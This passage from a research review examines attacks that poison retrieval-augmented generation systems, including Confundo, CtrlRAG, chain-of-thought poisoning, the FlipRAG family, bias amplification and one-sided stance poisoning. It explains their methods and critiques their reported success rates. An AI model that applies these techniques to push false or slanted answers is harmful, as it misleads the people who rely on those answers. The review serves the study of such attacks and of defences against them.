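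In the paper's example, a user asks how to fold a quilt. The unpoisoned system gives step-by-step instructions, while the poisoned system returns something irrelevant. Most people would notice at once and ask again or look elsewhere. A plausible but wrong folding method would be harder to spot, and a wrong answer about a drug dose could be dangerous. Irrelevant answers and plausible wrong ones count equally towards the 98%.

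The training helps explain the irrelevant answers. Hu and colleagues prompt their model to write a confident false claim related to the question, but they reward it with a word-overlap rule that an answer about a different subject easily satisfies. The final test doesn't require relevance either, because the detector can flag an irrelevant statement as readily as a dangerous one.

The paper doesn't specify which text the detector received, so we also can't tell from the figures whether the systems repeated the planted claims or invented further ones. An operator could trace planted claims to a document and delete them.

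The paper does not report how many of the poisoned answers were false answers to the question, irrelevant replies, refusals, or true answers worded differently. Reading and sorting a sample of them could settle much of this uncertainty. Without that breakdown, 98% is best read as the share of questions on which the system failed to give a normal, supported answer. The share with a believable falsehood could be almost as high or far lower.

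The comparison attacks are not very informative either. Hu and colleagues report that Confundo was up to 1.78 times as effective as two earlier methods, OoD and BEAST. Both come from research on misleading a language model directly through its prompt, and neither was made for a system that retrieves documents. Hu and colleagues did not include PoisonedRAG, which plants a false answer and so also keeps the system from giving the right one. Including it would have shown how much the new objective adds.

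The paper tested hallucination induction only on two models with 8 billion parameters each, which are small by current standards. Its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and other generators covered only chosen wrong answers. A stronger model might recognise that a passage has nothing to do with quilts and ignore it, which would be easier than recognising a false date, or it might follow the passage, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the factual test.

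Hu and colleagues measured the loss of correct answers more directly. They made a web page for a fictitious academic and added text that human visitors could not see. They present this as a defence for site owners who do not want other people's RAG systems to use their pages. A system could answer 40 questions about the academic correctly from the unprotected page, but only two once the page contained the hidden text. This is strong evidence of disruption on a subject no model could have known about beforehand, but the count again does not distinguish wrong answers from failures to answer.

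### CtrlRAG and the claim to be first

Hu and colleagues describe Confundo as the first use of RAG poisoning to amplify hallucination. An earlier attack has a very similar stated aim. Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlRAG*, first circulated their work in 2025 and named one of its two goals "hallucination amplification", which they define as making a system give factually incorrect and misleading responses. (The other goal is to produce answers with a negative tone.)

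In practice, each CtrlRAG document supports a wrong answer fixed in advance, and an attack succeeds only if the system gives that answer. This is a factual-error attack like PoisonedRAG under a different name, whereas Confundo's hallucination objective specifies only the answer to avoid. Hu and colleagues' claim therefore holds against CtrlRAG if "hallucination" means an unsupported answer that nobody chose beforehand, but if it means any false output, PoisonedRAG had already induced hallucinations in 2024. The disagreement is mostly about the definition, but CtrlRAG's success rates should not be compared directly with Confundo's 98% because they measure different things.

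CtrlRAG also assumes a more active attacker. Many RAG systems display their sources so that users can check an answer, and Sui and colleagues use that display as feedback. They plant a document, see where it ranks among the displayed sources, and change individual words to move it up while keeping the false claim intact. Unlike Confundo, CtrlRAG requires the attacker to query the system repeatedly and edit the planted document.

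The experiments planted five documents per question, and the retriever passed five documents to the generator. Sui and colleagues selected 50 questions from each dataset whose genuine documents matched them especially closely, because on random questions all the attacks succeeded too often to be compared. CtrlRAG still obtained its chosen answer from GPT-4o on 76% to 90% of questions, depending on the dataset. PoisonedRAG succeeded with GPT-4o on 54% of the selected Natural Questions items, far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported with PaLM 2. Both the generator and the questions had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone.

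Claude 3.5 was the most resistant model. CtrlRAG succeeded against it on 48% of Natural Questions items and 68% of HotpotQA items, but on 88% of MS MARCO items. According to Sui and colleagues, it could answer correctly even when every retrieved document was malicious, so those answers must have come from its training. They suggest that the MS MARCO questions were easier to attack because many ask for numbers, which models may memorize less well. If so, dates, prices and phone numbers, which people often look up with search systems, are particularly exposed.

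Sui and colleagues also tried CtrlRAG on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. They filled its collection with both authoritative and erroneous web pages, then reworded only the erroneous ones to make them rank higher. The program's answers changed on whether vaccines cause autism and whether AI shares are in a bubble. These are case studies without a success rate, but they show an attacker may not need to add a new falsehood to a collection that already contains some.

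### Planting reasoning instead of facts

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. They can compare passages as they do this, which should make an unsupported false claim easier to reject. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this process. Their planted documents imitate how a reasoning model weighs its sources and reaches a conclusion, but the conclusion is the attacker's chosen answer.

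Some of the same researchers later developed the idea further in *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In this attack, a second language model reads the target's visible reasoning, looks for the evidence that led it to reject the planted document, and rewrites the document accordingly. It can do this up to three times. Both papers compare an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with a reasoning model of the same size, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of 100 questions on which each attack produced the attacker's chosen answer.

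| What the attacker plants | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| A command to give the answer | 65% | 32% |
| False facts (PoisonedRAG) | 58% | 51% |
| False reasoning, 2025 version | 56% | 61% |
| False reasoning, 2026 version, before any rewriting | 53% | 56% |
| False reasoning, 2026 version, after rewriting | 72% | 74% |

The reasoning model was much better at resisting planted commands and slightly better at resisting false facts, but false reasoning did not lose effect in the same way. In the 2025 study, the extra wording in documents with false reasoning made them less similar to the question, so they were retrieved less often. They reached the top five for 89% of questions, compared with 99% for PoisonedRAG's documents. Once retrieved, they misled the reasoning model 68.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for PoisonedRAG's.

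Song and colleagues propose that the model mistakes the planted document for its own earlier reasoning, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. A document written as step-by-step reasoning also contains more supporting detail than a bare claim, and Fouilhé and colleagues' results show that a coherent passage is more persuasive than a single sentence even to models that do no explicit reasoning. A useful control would present the same details in ordinary prose, without imitating a chain of thought.

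In the 2026 experiment, the finished attack beat PoisonedRAG by 23 points on the reasoning model, 74% to 51%. Most of that gain came from rewriting the document in response to the target's answers, an advantage none of the competing attacks had. Without rewriting, the attack led by only five points on the reasoning model and did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG on the ordinary model. PoisonedRAG might also have improved if its documents had gone through three rounds of correction.

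AdversarialCoT is still a serious attack. Song and colleagues also tested it on three full-size reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5, with one planted document per question and five retrieved passages. The models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer on between 52% and 80% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers checked every outcome by hand, which avoids the main problems of text matching. One bad document determined the answer in most cases, even though these models can reason through conflicting evidence.

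Larger models seem less vulnerable. In the 2025 study, every attack became less effective as the reasoning model grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The documents in AdversarialCoT were usually less effective against models other than the one they were refined against, with a drop of 65% in the worst case, although documents written for GLM4.5 worked better on Qwen3 for two of the three datasets. An attacker who can read the target's reasoning can adapt to it. A service that shows only its final answer and sources would give the attacker less information, but how much this would weaken the attack is untested.

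## Laboratory experiments that shift opinions with edited documents

Articles for and against a four-day school week already exist. If the retriever passes on three passages and all three support the change, the generator's answer will probably favor it too, so an attacker mainly has to get articles on one side ranked above the rest.

A group based mainly at Wuhan University has developed three attacks of this kind, each broader than the last. FlippedRAG targets a single question, Topic-FlipRAG targets many questions on one topic, and DiscourseFlip targets a network of related topics.

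### One question at a time

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can ask the system any number of questions and edit a few of the documents it searches. The attacker knows which questions users will ask, but can't see the retriever, the generator or the prompt that joins them.

Without access to the retriever, an attacker can't calculate which edits would raise a document's rank, so Chen and colleagues build a substitute. They ask the target system questions and have it copy out the passages it retrieved, which reveals what the retriever ranks highly. They then train a small public ranking model to prefer those passages to others from the same collection. In a pilot in March 2025, ChatGPT with web search reproduced passages from its cited pages word for word, so at least one large consumer service exposed this information at the time.

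The substitute's top ten results overlapped with the real retriever's by 57% to 63%, which was close enough to be useful. Because the attacker can inspect the substitute, a program can search for a string of about 15 tokens that raises a document's score for the question and still reads fairly naturally. The attacker adds this string to the start of documents that already express the desired view and leaves their arguments unchanged.

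Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 30 ProCon questions, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment, in a collection of about 500,000 documents. They edited three to ten documents per question, and the retriever passed three documents to the generator. The generators were three open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. Depending on the retriever, the generator and the direction of the attack, 30% to 57% of answers moved towards the attacker's side. They reported an average shift of about 0.46 on a scale where 0 is opposition, 1 is neutrality and 2 is support. When they asked the unpoisoned system the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of answers counted as shifted under the same test, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

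A shift of 0.46 is slightly less than half a step. An answer counts as successfully "moved" even if it goes only from opposition to neutrality, which is a smaller change than the name FlippedRAG suggests, and a reader might see nothing wrong with such an answer. The sample is also small, with 30 questions, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The paper reports both 53% and 63% for what appears to be the same test, with identical retrieval results.

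The attack keeps a good part of its effect even if the attacker never queries the target. When Chen and colleagues replaced the substitute with the original public ranking model, which had not been trained on the target's output, the success rate fell by 7 to 20 points, to between 20% and 43%. The effect also depended on the retriever. The edits raised the wanted side's share of the top three passages by 37 points with the older Contriever, but by only 11 to 16 points with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the newest of the four retrievers.

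PoisonedRAG, which Chen and colleagues adapted to write extreme opinions instead of false facts, shifted answers slightly more than FlippedRAG did. The average shift was 0.76 against 0.70 towards support, and 0.83 against 0.70 towards opposition. PoisonedRAG begins each planted text with the user's question, and no other wording could match the question more closely. Chen and colleagues favor FlippedRAG, their own method, because it is harder to detect, whereas a spam filter can easily spot a copied question.

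### Many questions on one topic

Copying the question works only if the attacker knows it in advance. A user might ask whether binge-watching is good for you, whether it is addictive or relaxing, or what people think of the trend. In Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write 40 such questions for each ProCon topic and removed the near-duplicates. They tried to shift the answers to all the remaining questions by editing five documents.

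The assumed attacker can again query the system and edit a few documents, but this time doesn't train a substitute. The edits rely on a public ranking model and happen in two stages. In the first, a language model lists common themes in the expected questions, identifies those a document doesn't adequately cover, and adds them through small wording changes. These changes may affect at most a fifth of the text and must keep its stance. In the second stage, a program adds a string of about ten tokens, chosen to raise the document's average relevance to all the questions.

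Each stage has little effect alone. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the complete attack changed the stance of answers by 0.37 more than random variation did, on the same scale from 0 to 2. The language model's edits alone produced 0.10, and the added string alone produced 0.12. For this attack, a document has to match many different questions, and a ten-token string can hardly cover all their themes.

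Gong and colleagues made the task harder by editing the five documents least relevant to the topic among those with the stance they wanted. When they edited the five most relevant ones, the net change rose from 0.37 to 0.44. In the main experiment, which used the least relevant documents with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the average variation was about 0.49. Subtracting random variation leaves a net effect of about 0.25, or an eighth of the distance from full opposition to full support.

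This 0.25 is not directly comparable with FlippedRAG's 0.46, so it doesn't show that the later attack is weaker. FlippedRAG subtracts any movement away from the attacker's side, whereas Topic-FlipRAG's measure ignores direction. The shift towards the attacker's side in Topic-FlipRAG could be anything up to 0.49. The retrieval results suggest that much of the movement was towards that side, because its share of the top three passages rose by 22 to 26 points with Contriever.

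PoisonedRAG did much worse in this experiment than in Chen and colleagues' test, with a net effect of only 0.09 to 0.14. Each of its documents began with one question picked at random from the topic's set, which helps much less when a user asks one of the other questions. PoisonedRAG, the simplest attack, therefore performs about as well as FlippedRAG on one known question, but not when the attacker has to anticipate many.

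### A small budget over a network of topics

An operator can guard a sensitive question against manipulation, for instance by telling the model to stay neutral on it. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can work through related questions instead. For example, an attacker who wants people to believe that AI shares are in a bubble could plant documents about Microsoft's share price, the returns on AI investment and the dot-com crash, so that answers on all these subjects lean towards that view. A user who asks about several of them may come to believe in the bubble without asking about it.

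The assumed attacker can add ten documents and can't see inside the system. The main difficulty is deciding what those ten documents should cover. Gong and colleagues start from a root topic A and a network N(A) of topics related to it, with one question for each. For a planted document p, let S(p) be the set of topics for which the retriever selects p and the answer moves to the attacker's side. With room for M documents, the attacker wants to

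maximise |S(p₁) ∪ S(p₂) ∪ … ∪ S(p_M)| / |N(A)|.

Computer scientists call this a maximum coverage problem. Each topic counts only once, so a document adds nothing by changing an answer that another document has already changed. Suppose that in Alder Valley, document A would change the answers about teacher recruitment, salaries and bus fuel. Document B would change those about salaries, bus fuel and childcare, and document C those about test results and school sport. An attacker with room for two documents does better with A and C, which together change five answers, than with A and B, which change four, even though B alone changes more answers than C.

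Finding the exact best combination becomes impractical as the network grows, and the attacker can only learn a document's S(p) by testing it. DiscourseFlip therefore builds its collection one document at a time. A program links two topics if searches for them return similar documents or if a language model identifies a causal connection between them. An AI agent drafts a text for the most central group of topics not yet covered and tests it on a stand-in generator. It then extends the text to neighbouring groups for as long as the draft keeps working, and adjusts the wording to improve retrieval. Unlike the two earlier attacks, DiscourseFlip writes new arguments.

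Gong and colleagues tested DiscourseFlip with 5,843 questions on 40 root topics from politics, sport, entertainment and society. The collection held about 680,000 chunks of real web search results, and the retriever passed the top five to the generator. With ten planted documents per root topic, between 12% and 33% of answers moved towards the attacker's side. The table gives the results for attacks meant to create support, using Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and ten planted documents per root topic for each method. "Retrieved" is the share of questions for which at least one planted text reached the top five.

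| Attack | BGE retriever: retrieved | BGE retriever: answers moved | Qwen3-Embedding: retrieved | Qwen3-Embedding: answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 8.8% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 20.4% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| DiscourseFlip | 44.5% | 27.1% | 16.3% | 12.1% |

With Qwen3-Embedding, the two older attacks almost never got a text into the top five results, yet 4.5% of answers still counted as shifted. Planted text can't have caused most of those shifts. They probably come from small variations in the generator or in the model that labels the answers, and a similar amount of noise presumably contributes to DiscourseFlip's 12.1%. DiscourseFlip's 27.1% with BGE is far enough above 4.5% to leave little doubt that the attack works with that retriever.

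Adding documents brought diminishing returns. The average shift in stance nearly doubled when the budget rose from five documents to fifteen, but grew by only about an eighth between fifteen and twenty. By fifteen, each central topic already had a document, so further documents could cover only peripheral topics.

Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The generator had instructions to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth, even where it conflicted with what the model had learned. And the versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 that the paper cites are "abliterated", meaning altered to suppress refusals. An ordinary model with a more cautious prompt might hedge more often. The results also average over the whole network, including the root question, so they don't show how far the answer about an AI bubble would move if every planted document were about something else.

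### What 6.8 documents per 100 questions means

Gong and colleagues report that DiscourseFlip needs 6.8 planted documents to affect 100 questions, compared with 23.8 for Topic-FlipRAG and 500 for FlippedRAG. The word "affect" is misleading because the calculation seems to include every question the attack targeted, whether or not the answer changed. Ten documents for 146 questions come to 6.8 per 100. The other two figures fit this reading, since five documents for 21 questions come to 23.8 per 100 and five documents for one question come to 500. The figures show how thinly each attack spreads its documents, but not how well it works.

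DiscourseFlip needs roughly 20 to 60 documents for every 100 answers it shifts, depending on the retriever. FlippedRAG, with five documents per question and its own success rates, would need roughly 900 to 1,700. A wide target therefore still requires fewer documents when only shifted answers are counted, although the two attacks were tested with different questions, collections and prompts.

The equal-budget experiment is a better guide. With BGE and Llama 3.1, DiscourseFlip moved 27% of answers towards support and 33% towards opposition. For Topic-FlipRAG, the paper reports 9% and 13% in its main results, but 13% and 20% in a breakdown by subject that should match them. DiscourseFlip was therefore between 1.6 and 3 times as effective. Part of that lead may come from how the researchers adapted the older method. They randomly divided each network into ten sets of questions and treated each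 set as a target, whereas Topic-FlipRAG was built for sets of similar questions. The comparison did not include FlippedRAG.

### A test by another group

All the results so far come from the attacks' own inventors. Hu and colleagues, who developed Confundo, compared it with FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG on ProCon questions, aiming to make a system give negative answers. With Qwen3-8b as the generator, 6% of answers were negative before any attack. Confundo raised this to 60%, while neither of the other methods raised it above 10%. The results with Llama3-8b were similar. Hu and colleagues suggest that the retriever may have missed the other methods' texts or that the generator may have given them little weight, but they do not say how often each happened.

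Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap between this 10% rate and the 30% to 57% that Chen and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues cut every document into chunks of 128 tokens. FlippedRAG puts its string of words at the start of a document, so only the first chunk of a long article would benefit, and that chunk may contain little of the argument. Topic-FlipRAG spreads its added themes through the text, so chunking would split them across several index entries. Confundo's planted texts are only about 30 words long, and its training prepared them for being cut in two. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Hu and colleagues varied the chunk size only for factual errors.

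The number of planted documents may matter just as much. Confundo plants one text per question by default, and the paper does not state how many the competing attacks planted. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, FlippedRAG had at least three documents competing for the three places in the generator's context, enough to fill it. Its success rate rose as they increased the number from one to three, and more slowly after that. If Hu and colleagues gave FlippedRAG only one document, two unmanipulated passages would normally have remained alongside it.

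The scoring probably distorted the comparison most. Hu and colleagues counted answers with a negative tone, while the FlipRAG methods try to change an answer's stance. Chen and colleagues record a success if FlippedRAG shifts an answer from supporting a proposal to being neutral, but a neutral answer does not sound negative, and a calmly worded opposing answer may not either. Confundo, however, had been rewarded in training for producing the negative tone that the test measured.

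For these reasons the 10% is poor evidence that the FlipRAG attacks fail to shift opinions, and the 60% does not show that Confundo shifts them further. The 60% does show that one short text can make a small model's answers sound much more negative. Applying a stance judge to the same stored answers would give a fairer comparison with little extra work. The test is still a useful warning about the Wuhan group's figures, which come from systems whose chunking and document budgets suited the attacks. None of the three papers used a leading commercial model as the generator.

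### Hostile tone and social stereotypes

CtrlRAG's second goal, which Sui and colleagues call emotion manipulation, is sometimes grouped with these attacks but relies on prompt injection. The planted text contains an instruction for the generator to respond with a certain emotion from the viewpoint of someone hostile to the subject, such as a business competitor or a political opponent. It also includes a short description of the subject to help the retriever find the text. In the FlipRAG attacks, the generator instead summarises an argument.

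Sui and colleagues scored the answers with Google's sentiment service, which runs from −1 for strongly negative to +1 for strongly positive. The average was −0.34 for GPT-4o, −0.68 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.04 for Claude 3.5. Claude's scores differed widely by subject, from +0.34 on science to −0.54 on religion, so its near-zero average is not evidence of near-complete resistance. None of these scores measures an answer's position on a disputed question.

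*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BRRA, an attack designed to strengthen a model's prejudices about social groups. One example is a question about who performs well in maths, taken from BBQ, a set of test questions about stereotypes. The system replies neutrally before it is poisoned and answers according to gender afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that the attack increased bias in several mainstream models.

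BRRA needs more access than the other attacks. Besides planting documents, the attacker alters the embeddings so that the planted texts lie closer to the expected questions, which someone who only publishes a web page can't do. The attacker also turns the system's biased answers into new documents and adds them to the knowledge base, so the bias builds up over time. Success also means something different. When a question gives no information about two people's ability in maths, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and any lean towards one group is an error, whereas the debate about the four-day week offers grounds for choosing a side.

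## Laboratory experiments with true but one-sided documents

An operator who suspects a factual-error attack can check the planted claim, find it false and delete the page. Checking documents one by one can't detect stance poisoning, because the planted pages contain no false claims. They do harm by displacing pages that make other arguments, and nothing in the answer or its sources shows that those arguments are missing.

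### BadRAG's selective facts

The idea goes back at least to *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which called it "Selective-Fact as an Attack". The attack aimed to make GPT-4 answer negatively whenever a question mentioned Donald Trump. With negative passages composed for the purpose, only 4.19% of answers were negative. Ten passages drawn from real news articles critical of Trump raised the share of negative answers from 0.22% to 72%. Xue and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recognised the composed passages as malicious, while the published articles were probably already part of its training data.

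The same method made 79% of GPT-4's answers about TikTok negative, but only 30% of its answers to questions containing the word "Chinese". Claude 3 Opus was more resistant on all three subjects, with negative answers in 53% of cases for Trump, 76% for TikTok and 17% for "Chinese".

BadRAG did not test one-sided truth alone, however. To make the passages rank highly for questions containing the chosen word, the attacker needed a copy of the retriever to compute a meaningless string of text. The researchers also counted negative answers, so a fair summary of justified criticism scored the same as an unfair attack.

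### Stance poisoning at four doses

In an experiment published in October 2026, Yang and colleagues used no special strings or trigger words. They wrote five questions on each of 42 controversial topics, 210 in all. Their knowledge base of about 52,000 documents included human-written texts from ProCon for and against each proposal, around 35 per topic. A language model rewrote ProCon material into documents of 45 to 82 words, seven for each side of each topic. The researchers planted two, four, five or seven of these per topic, either all in favour or all against. The retriever passed five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the answers.

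Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents, three for each side of each topic. After a review of the disputed cases, all 252 passed. Each took a clear side, and the ProCon passages supplied to the checkers supported all of its checkable claims. This shows that the documents were faithful to ProCon. If an advocate quoted there had used a wrong figure, a planted document could repeat it and still pass.

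The table gives the stance score, from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in support).

| Planted documents per topic | Average share of the topic's ProCon documents | Score with supporting documents planted | Score with opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

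A score of +0.373 means that 78 more of the 209 usable answers supported the proposal than opposed it. Without poisoning, the difference was nine. With seven opposing documents per topic, 68 more answers opposed the proposal than supported it. The differences grew steadily in both directions, which is better evidence of an effect than any single score.

Yang and colleagues report an unpoisoned baseline, the +0.043 in the top row, but they compare the poisoned scores with 0. The choice matters at the lowest dose, two supporting documents per topic, where the 95% confidence interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215. They count this effect as distinguishable from 0 because the interval excludes 0, but the interval includes the baseline. The other seven intervals exclude the baseline. The experiment therefore shows clearly that four supporting documents per topic shift the answers, but the evidence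 for two is weaker.

Measuring from the baseline also changes which direction looks stronger. At the highest dose, supporting documents moved the score by 0.330 and opposing documents by 0.368. The difference is too small to mean much, and the baseline is uncertain because it comes from older answers for which the researchers had not recorded the exact model version.

### What the planted share is a share of

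The 18.9% in the table is a share of only the ProCon documents on each topic, averaged over the 42 topics. The 294 documents planted at that dose made up about 0.6% of the whole knowledge base.

Of the five documents the generator received per question, an average of 1.74 (35%) were planted in the supporting runs and 1.42 (28%) in the opposing runs. Planted documents therefore made up a much larger share of the retrieved documents than of the topic's documents. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. The short, direct planted texts may have matched the questions better than the human-written ones, which ran to as many as 361 words. Wu and Saxena cite earlier research in which retrievers favoured text written by language models, and that preference may also have contributed.

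The distinction matters for estimating how much an attacker would need to publish. Seven documents are a substantial addition to 35. If the original documents were evenly split between two sides, adding seven to one side would change the split to about 58% against 42%. On a subject with thousands of competing pages, the retriever might not pass any of the seven to the generator. The experiment used only one retriever and one source of questions, so it can't show how the number of documents needed would change with the size of the collection.

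The planted documents may have changed the answers both by selecting facts and by recommending a position. One calls voting machines with a paper trail "the superior path". Researchers could separate the two influences by planting documents that report the same facts without drawing a conclusion. The original documents may also have worked partly by repetition, since they restate ProCon arguments that the knowledge base probably already contained.

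### How much the prompt contributed

In every run, the prompt required the model to answer directly in three to five sentences, using only the retrieved documents, without refusing or calling the evidence insufficient. The unpoisoned system had the same instructions and scored close to 0, so the instructions did not create the lean. They may still have determined how much of the documents' lean reached the answers. Jeripity Venkata's experiment on false statements showed how much an instruction about which source to trust can change a model's answers.

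Yang and colleagues always restricted the model to the five documents, so the effect of that restriction is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from a run in which they added a paragraph telling the model to weigh both sides evenly. At the highest dose, the score fell from +0.373 to +0.256 with supporting documents and moved only from −0.325 to −0.291 with opposing ones, so most of the lean remained. But the model still couldn't supply an argument that none of the documents contained, and the five-sentence limit would also have made minority arguments easy to drop.

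An ordinary assistant's answer to the same question might shift less, because the assistant could add what it learned in training. The published scores best describe the effect on a system built to stay strictly within its documents, as many company and research tools are.

### Four more generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the highest dose with four other models, keeping the questions, retrieved documents and judge the same. The last column below gives the difference between each model's two scores.

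| Generator | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |

Only Claude has an unpoisoned baseline, so the distance between each model's two scores is the fairest way to compare the models. It also helps explain Gemma's weak response to opposing documents. If Gemma had started with a lean towards "yes" but otherwise reacted like the others, both of its scores would have been higher and the distance between them would have stayed at about 0.8, but it was about half that.

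Missing answers don't explain the difference either. Gemma had 18 excluded answers in the supporting run and nine in the opposing run. Even if all 27 had followed the planted documents, the distance would have risen only to about 0.51. Gemma may give documents less weight in general, or its answers to some questions may stay the same whatever the documents contain. Earlier research on the political leanings of language models does little to settle which is right because, as *MillStone* (2025) points out, it had not measured the effect of arguments placed in the prompt.

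### Epistemic bias injection

Wu and Saxena's attack, epistemic bias injection, uses generated passages, so it doesn't depend on finding suitable articles. A language model writes eight passages on a question from different viewpoints, and a program ranks them by polarization score, which is their position along the line on which they differ most. The attacker picks the passage at one extreme and has the model write ten variations on it. The attacker needs no access to the target's retriever or generator.

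The experiment tested the attack on 452 open-ended questions, with a knowledge base of 4,662 Wikipedia pages and five retrieved passages per question. A single planted passage reached the top five almost every time. When five passages were planted, each a version of one author's opinion, they made up more than 90% of the retrieved passages, and the share that were genuine and relevant fell from 64% to about 6%.

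An earlier version of the paper gives the shifts by model. Each figure below is the average change in the answers' polarization score, as a percentage of the average distance from zero of the same model's unpoisoned answers. The two figures in each cell are for attacks towards the low and high ends of the scale.

| Generator | 1 planted passage | 5 planted passages | 10 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
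| Llama-3-8B | 79% / 100% | 132% / 179% | 140% / 178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67% / 92% | 125% / 203% | 132% / 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% / 36% | 115% / 185% | 122% / 201% |

Wu and Saxena conclude that larger models are no more robust. The columns for five and ten passages support this, but there the generator received almost nothing except planted text, so it had little else to base its answer on. When four of the five passages were genuine, GPT-4.1 shifted much less than the two smaller models. Its real advantage may be even greater, because the measure ignores the direction of a change and so counts random variation between answers as a shift. The tables don't compare two sets of unpoisoned answers, which would show how much of the 36% to 40% is due to chance.

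With five planted passages, the answers clearly leaned the same way as the retrieved text. When the percentages are converted back into scores, the retrieved text moved about 0.157 towards the high end and the DeepSeek model's answers moved 0.122. Towards the low end, the text moved 0.113 and the answers 0.075. The answers therefore moved about two thirds to four fifths as far as the passages did. The prompt in these tests asked the model to think critically and reach its own conclusion, and didn't confine it to the documents. One-sided text can therefore shift answers without the kind of restriction that Yang and colleagues used, although asking for a conclusion also discourages the model from surveying both sides.

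Percentage shifts are a poor way to compare datasets. On open-ended questions adapted from HotpotQA, the shift reached 454%, but only because the scores for unpoisoned answers were so close to zero. The absolute shift was about 0.059, smaller than the 0.075 for the equivalent attack on the Wikipedia questions. On a collection of Reddit discussions, the shift never exceeded 38%. Genuine passages there outnumbered the planted ones by at least five to one, which probably limited the effect, as at the lower doses tested by Yang and colleagues.

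The evidence that every planted passage was true is weaker here. Wu and Saxena ran the passages through WikiCheck, an automatic fact-checker based on Wikipedia. It could not decide on about 70% of sentences, whether planted or genuine. Among the rest, it supported 73% to 79% of the planted sentences and 63% of the genuine ones. Because it rejected more than a third of the genuine Wikipedia sentences it could decide on, its results can't establish that the planted passages were true. The test does show that such a tool would not pick out the planted passages.

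Wu and Saxena also acknowledge that nobody knows how large a shift in the polarization score would change a reader's mind. A doubled score could reflect a plain endorsement or a few stronger adjectives.

### Where advocacy ends

Suppose the Alder Valley teachers' union publishes seven short pages, under its own name, about how the four-day week has helped the district recruit. Every statement is true, and the union hopes AI search will pick up the pages. If Yang and colleagues had planted the same pages, they would have called them poisoned and recorded the same change in the answers. Wu and Saxena compare their attack to selective reporting in journalism, and BadRAG used articles by reporters who had no part in any attack.

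One-sidedness can't distinguish manipulated documents from legitimate ones, because most of the material that makes a balanced answer possible is also one-sided. ProCon's own texts are an example. Yang and colleagues had 738 in favour and 740 against. Editors had balanced the two sides with more care than most archives receive, which probably helped keep the unpoisoned score close to 0.

Yang and colleagues define an attack by its purpose, which is to skew the answers by adding documents. But the union also wants to change the answers, for the same reason it would write to a newspaper. A better test is whether the publisher deceives anyone about who is speaking or interferes with how the system finds documents. By that test, the union's pages are advocacy, and would be even if there were seventy of them. They would become an attack if the union published them under the names of invented parents'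 groups, put them in the district's private archive without permission, or added strings meant only for the retriever, as FlippedRAG and BadRAG do.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) simulated fake social-media accounts that posted only truthful fragments about six news events, arranged to suggest rumours that none of the fragments stated. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although nothing in the posts established the order of the deaths. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. Some rumours went only slightly beyond the posts. In an example about a shooting in Ottawa, the posts already mentioned reports of the suspect's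 conversion to Islam, and the rumour was that he had converted.

Researchers who study human communication use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. A single named author can palter, but readers who know the author's interest can allow for it. Fake accounts remove that protection because they make one person's selection of facts look like agreement among several witnesses.

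A RAG system that discards authorship information can present one party's case as independent evidence, even if that party signed every document. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained only the body text of each document, without its title. Unless the text named its author, the prompt didn't show whether seven documents came from seven observers or from one campaign office. Repeating the experiment with publishers' names attached would show whether models discount an interested source when it is identified.

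Judging sources by whether they deceive identifies who has behaved badly, but the resident gets the same lopsided answer whether the pages came from an honest union or an invented parents' group. An operator who wants balanced answers therefore has to look at the mix of documents, whatever its cause. Answers can be one-sided even without planted documents. For one question, whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter, Yang and colleagues' defence removed the only planted document retrieved. Five genuine ones remained, three in favour and two against, and the answer still supported the sale.

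## Experiments on how readers respond to manipulated answers

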